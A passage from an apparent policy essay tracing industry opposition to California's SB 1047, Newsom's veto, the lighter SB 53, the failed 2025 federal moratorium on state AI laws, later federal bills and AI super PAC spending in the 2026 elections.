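Andreessen Horowitz complained that SB 1047 had no link to California, then immediately wrote that the bill would not regulate developers outside the state, "allowing developers to avoid its burdens by moving". Y Combinator had also warned that companies would leave. Andreessen Horowitz's two claims cannot both be true, because if the bill applied to developers everywhere, they could not avoid it by moving to Texas.

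Lawyers often argue in the alternative, but Ramaswamy did not do so in the letter. He could have argued that the bill would be unconstitutional if a court read it broadly and easy to avoid if a court read it narrowly. The narrow reading would also undercut his main argument, because a law that leaves developers in other states alone burdens interstate commerce much less.

Moving out of California might not have worked even on a narrow reading of the bill. A company that trained its model in Texas could argue that California had no say over its precautions before training, but it would have a weaker argument about the safeguards it owed when it released the model to customers in California. The pork producers also farmed in other states, and they had to follow California's rule for the meat they sold in California. The legislature could have settled the bill's reach by adding a few words about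 doing business in California, but Ramaswamy did not ask for them.

His constitutional argument did not require Congress to act. Preemption needs a federal statute, but a company can bring a dormant Commerce Clause challenge in court without one. If a challenge had succeeded, the court would have struck down California's rules without replacing them. Congress could still have regulated developers itself or let the states do so. a16z's *Who Regulates AI* comes from a later period, when the firm was making federal proposals, but it makes the same objection to state laws aimed at how models are built.

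Chamber of Progress said on its campaign page that computer code is speech and that SB 1047 would be a "prior restraint", meaning a restriction the government imposes before anyone has spoken. The First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states, so if this was right, a federal version of SB 1047 would have been unconstitutional too.

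## What did the same organisations do after the veto?

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 without accepting the argument that California should wait for Congress. When the state tried again to regulate AI in 2025, CalChamber and TechNet negotiated over the new bill and Chamber of Progress opposed it. Andreessen Horowitz changed its position the most. It had asked Congress for nothing in 2024, but by the end of 2025 it wanted a federal AI law that would require much less of developers than SB 1047 would have.

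No statement from Y Combinator turned up on California's 2025 law, the attempt in Congress to suspend state AI laws, or a federal framework, though it may have taken a position on any of them.

### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill would hold a large model to strict standards even for its most basic functions, whether or not it was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

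The complaint about basic functions resembles the opponents' preference for rules on how AI is used. The complaint about smaller models, however, implies broader regulation, since a law that covered them would regulate more developers. Newsom also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not afford to wait for a catastrophe.

Newsom disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks. He treated inaction in Congress as a reason for the state to act, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", "especially absent federal action by Congress", as long as it rested on evidence. Like CalChamber's coalition, he cited the work of the federal AI Safety Institute, but as evidence that could inform a state law.

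The California Chamber of Commerce seems to have expected another bill. In its *CalChamber Statement on Governor’s Veto of SB 1047*, president Jennifer Barrera thanked Newsom and said that work on new standards would follow in 2025.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study how California should regulate the most advanced models. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, a system for reporting incidents and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Senator Wiener based SB 53 on those recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto (California Governor's Office, 2025).

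SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but requires much less. A developer above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Smaller companies above the threshold only have to publish basic facts about their models. All developers above the threshold must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation. The law does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability, and it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

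Chamber of Progress still opposed SB 53. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted in July, the group called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and said that developers would have to plan for "speculative or unrealistic" misuse. It feared that the published reports would help attackers and competitors. It also objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs, although the version before the committee had no cost threshold. The group wanted coverage to depend on a model's capabilities and uses. The quoted letter does not ask California to wait for Congress.

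CalChamber, TechNet and other trade groups took the position of "oppose unless amended". In July they asked for many changes, and legislators made several of them. A later Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysis, from September, lists amendments meant to address opponents' concerns:

- The Attorney General lost the power to change which developers the bill covered.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
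- Developers could meet the transparency requirement with the model documentation they already published.
- Honest and reasonable mistakes no longer counted as false statements.

Amendments also removed the bill's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. CalChamber and TechNet thanked Wiener for the improvements but kept their position. They still wanted companies to have 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, more flexible deadlines for incident reports, and no special whistleblower rules for AI companies. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest amendments.

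Their main complaint was that the law covered developers based on their size instead of the danger of their models. They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a highly capable model with fewer resources. This was consistent with what they had said about SB 1047, and Newsom's experts shared the concern. But a developer can estimate its computing before training starts, while no one can learn what a model can do without testing it. The experts therefore suggested using computing as an easy first filter to decide which developers deserve a closer look.

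In 2024, CalChamber and its partners had told Newsom that the following year they would support "something similar" to the existing federal measures and voluntary commitments. SB 53 was about as close to that as a binding law could be, because it mostly required large developers to publish and keep promises they wrote themselves. CalChamber and TechNet did negotiate, and the quoted parts of their letters do not repeat their earlier objection to any regulation of AI development. But they never supported the bill, even after legislators had weakened it.

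Anthropic did support it. The company told the legislature that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state rules, but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also argued that without a legal requirement, competition might push developers to cut back their own safety programmes.

Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and NetChoice are not on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. But Collin McCune, who leads government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, warned that the law "risks squeezing out startups", according to a newsletter from Project Liberty. Few startups train models with 10^26 operations, and those that do have only the lighter duties if their revenue is below $500 million.

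### The moratorium

While California was working on SB 53, Republicans in Congress tried to suspend state AI laws through the 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Farlow explains in *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”* that the moratorium would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing most laws specific to AI, for ten years in the first version and five in a later one. It contained no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and President Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July 2025. If the ten-year version had passed, California probably could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035.

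Andreessen Horowitz had shown interest in the idea months earlier. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (February 2025), Matt Perault, who works on AI policy at the firm, discussed a House task force's suggestion that Congress pause state regulation while researchers gathered evidence. He thought a pause could establish "a national approach to AI" while the technology was young and still let states regulate later. But a pause would lead to a national approach only if Congress used the time to write one.

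NetChoice publicly supported the moratorium. A search found no statement on it from CalChamber, TechNet or Chamber of Progress, though they may still have had a position. TechNet had asked Congress for "full federal preemption" in October 2024, but it had also asked for a single federal standard, which the moratorium did not provide.

### How Andreessen Horowitz came to ask for a federal law

Perault's February article was also an early statement of the firm's new position on Congress. He wrote that the federal government should be responsible for laws on the "design, construction, and performance" of AI models. That left open whether anyone should write such laws, but he concluded that regulation should focus on how people use AI "rather than its development".

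In March the firm sent both ideas to the White House. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) asked the federal government to lead in regulating a national market for AI models and to "regulate harms, not AI model development". They pointed out that no law dictates how to build a computer. Together, these requests would put Congress in charge of regulating AI development but have it impose very few rules on it.

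By September the firm was arguing that states could not step in either. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, wrote that inaction by Congress "does not give states the authority to fill the gap with sweeping AI laws". This is nearly the reverse of Newsom's view. It is also misleading, because states' authority comes from their general power to protect their residents, not from inaction by Congress. The dormant Commerce Clause only limits that power.

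In December 2025 a16z published *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a nine-part plan which declared that "the time for congressional action is now". Much of it concerns misuse, children's safety, worker training, research and the government's own use of AI. The parts on transparency and national security come closest to the subject of SB 1047.

| SB 1047, final version | Andreessen Horowitz's plan |
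|---|---|
| Write, follow and publish a safety protocol before training | No such duty |
| Protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down | No such duty; the government would buy AI tools for cyber defence |
| Test for critical harm before release | A federal office could test for dangerous capabilities; no stated duty for developers to take part |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No such rule |
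| Hire an independent auditor every year | No such duty |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | No such duty; antitrust exceptions would let companies share information about misuse |
| Send the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance | No such duty; developers would publish basic facts about their models |
| Face penalties based on the cost of training | Existing criminal and civil law, with targeted additions |
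| Protect whistleblowers | Not mentioned |
| Check customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | Not mentioned |
| Plan a public computing cluster | A national institute could offer computing and data to startups and researchers |

The basic facts would include who built the model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, what it is for, which languages it supports and what its terms of use are. Less powerful models would be exempt. SB 53 requires a similar list from frontier developers with revenue below $500 million. If a federal law replaced SB 53 with the firm's list, the largest developers would have to disclose roughly what California requires of the smaller ones, and the duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents would end.

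The testing proposal was a bigger change. In 2024 Anjney Midha, one of the firm's partners, had dismissed the idea that models would go rogue. The December plan suggested that a federal office measure whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or could "evade human control". Such tests might supply the evidence the firm had said was missing. But the plan described the office as "one option" and did not specify what should happen if a model failed the tests.

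The plan's position on cyberattacks is hard to follow. The firm warned that AI could let many more people attack critical infrastructure, then wrote that AI creates no new risk overall because it also helps defenders. That would be true only if defenders gained at least as much as attackers, and a small hospital with old software may gain very little.

In its plan, a16z wanted a statute "expressly establishing congressional leadership in regulating AI development", with protected areas where states could still regulate use and hear injury claims. The plan did not use the word "preemption", but states would need protected areas only if federal law displaced their power elsewhere. So by the end of 2025 the firm wanted federal law to preempt state rules on development and impose a few duties. It has also kept working on court challenges. In 2026, a16z's *The Evidence Gap* called for reforms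 to help judges weigh the burdens of state AI laws against their benefits.

### The arguments over one national rule

The main argument for a national rule is that AI models cross state lines. Perault compared them to a messaging app that had to work differently in Florida and California. He argued that large companies could afford to comply with many state laws but that startups, some of which had no lawyer, could not, and that delays would help China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar case to a House subcommittee and urged Congress "to act promptly" (Thierer, 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*).

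State laws on frontier models differ. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's SB 53 gives them 15 days in most cases. New York's maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation, ten times California's. A company could meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, so the rules add work but don't conflict. They also apply mainly to the largest developers, which weakens the argument about startups. That argument is stronger for state laws that cover ordinary businesses using AI.

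Critics answer that preempting state laws without imposing federal duties amounts to no regulation. The moratorium proposed in 2025 is the clearest example. "No regulation" is a slight exaggeration, because developers would still have faced negligence claims and general criminal law, but neither requires a developer to test its model before release. The criticism is weaker against a federal law that contains safety duties, and by 2026 some members of Congress were trying to write one.

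### The White House and Congress

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked his advisers to draft a proposal for a federal law that would override state laws that conflict with his policy. The order could not override state laws as broadly as the moratorium would have. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development and not create a new federal body to write AI rules.

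The main proposals in Congress went further in regulating developers:

- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) explains. It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
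- In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would make developers of the most advanced models design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge that decision in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the bill would also override state AI laws and that the negotiators had not published a text.
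- The same month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported.

The House draft would combine preemption with more frequent audits than SB 1047 required. Unions and consumer advocates objected to its limits on the states, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate proposal resembles SB 1047 more closely but is stricter in one respect, because it would let the government stop a model's release. SB 1047 would have let the developer judge whether a model was safe to release, subject to a later lawsuit.

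The opponents' response to either bill would show whether they objected to the duties in SB 1047 or only to California imposing them. I found no response to either bill from any of the six organisations. The Senate proposal goes far beyond what Andreessen Horowitz asked for in its plan.

### Money and the 2026 elections

Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, also tried to influence who would write the federal law. Each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections). Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that the network wanted light regulation and one national rulebook that overrode state laws. Its main rival, Public First, had substantial support from Anthropic and wanted stronger safeguards.

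Leading the Future's most expensive race was for a congressional seat in New York. In the June Democratic primary, it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was only a partial success for opponents of regulation.

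In November the network's committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Much of the network's other general election spending went to safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that candidates backed by the two industries had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. However, most of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry, so the count is weaker evidence about the AI industry's spending.

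Many members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules, but Trump can veto them, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, saw this as a chance for a compromise with lighter rules.
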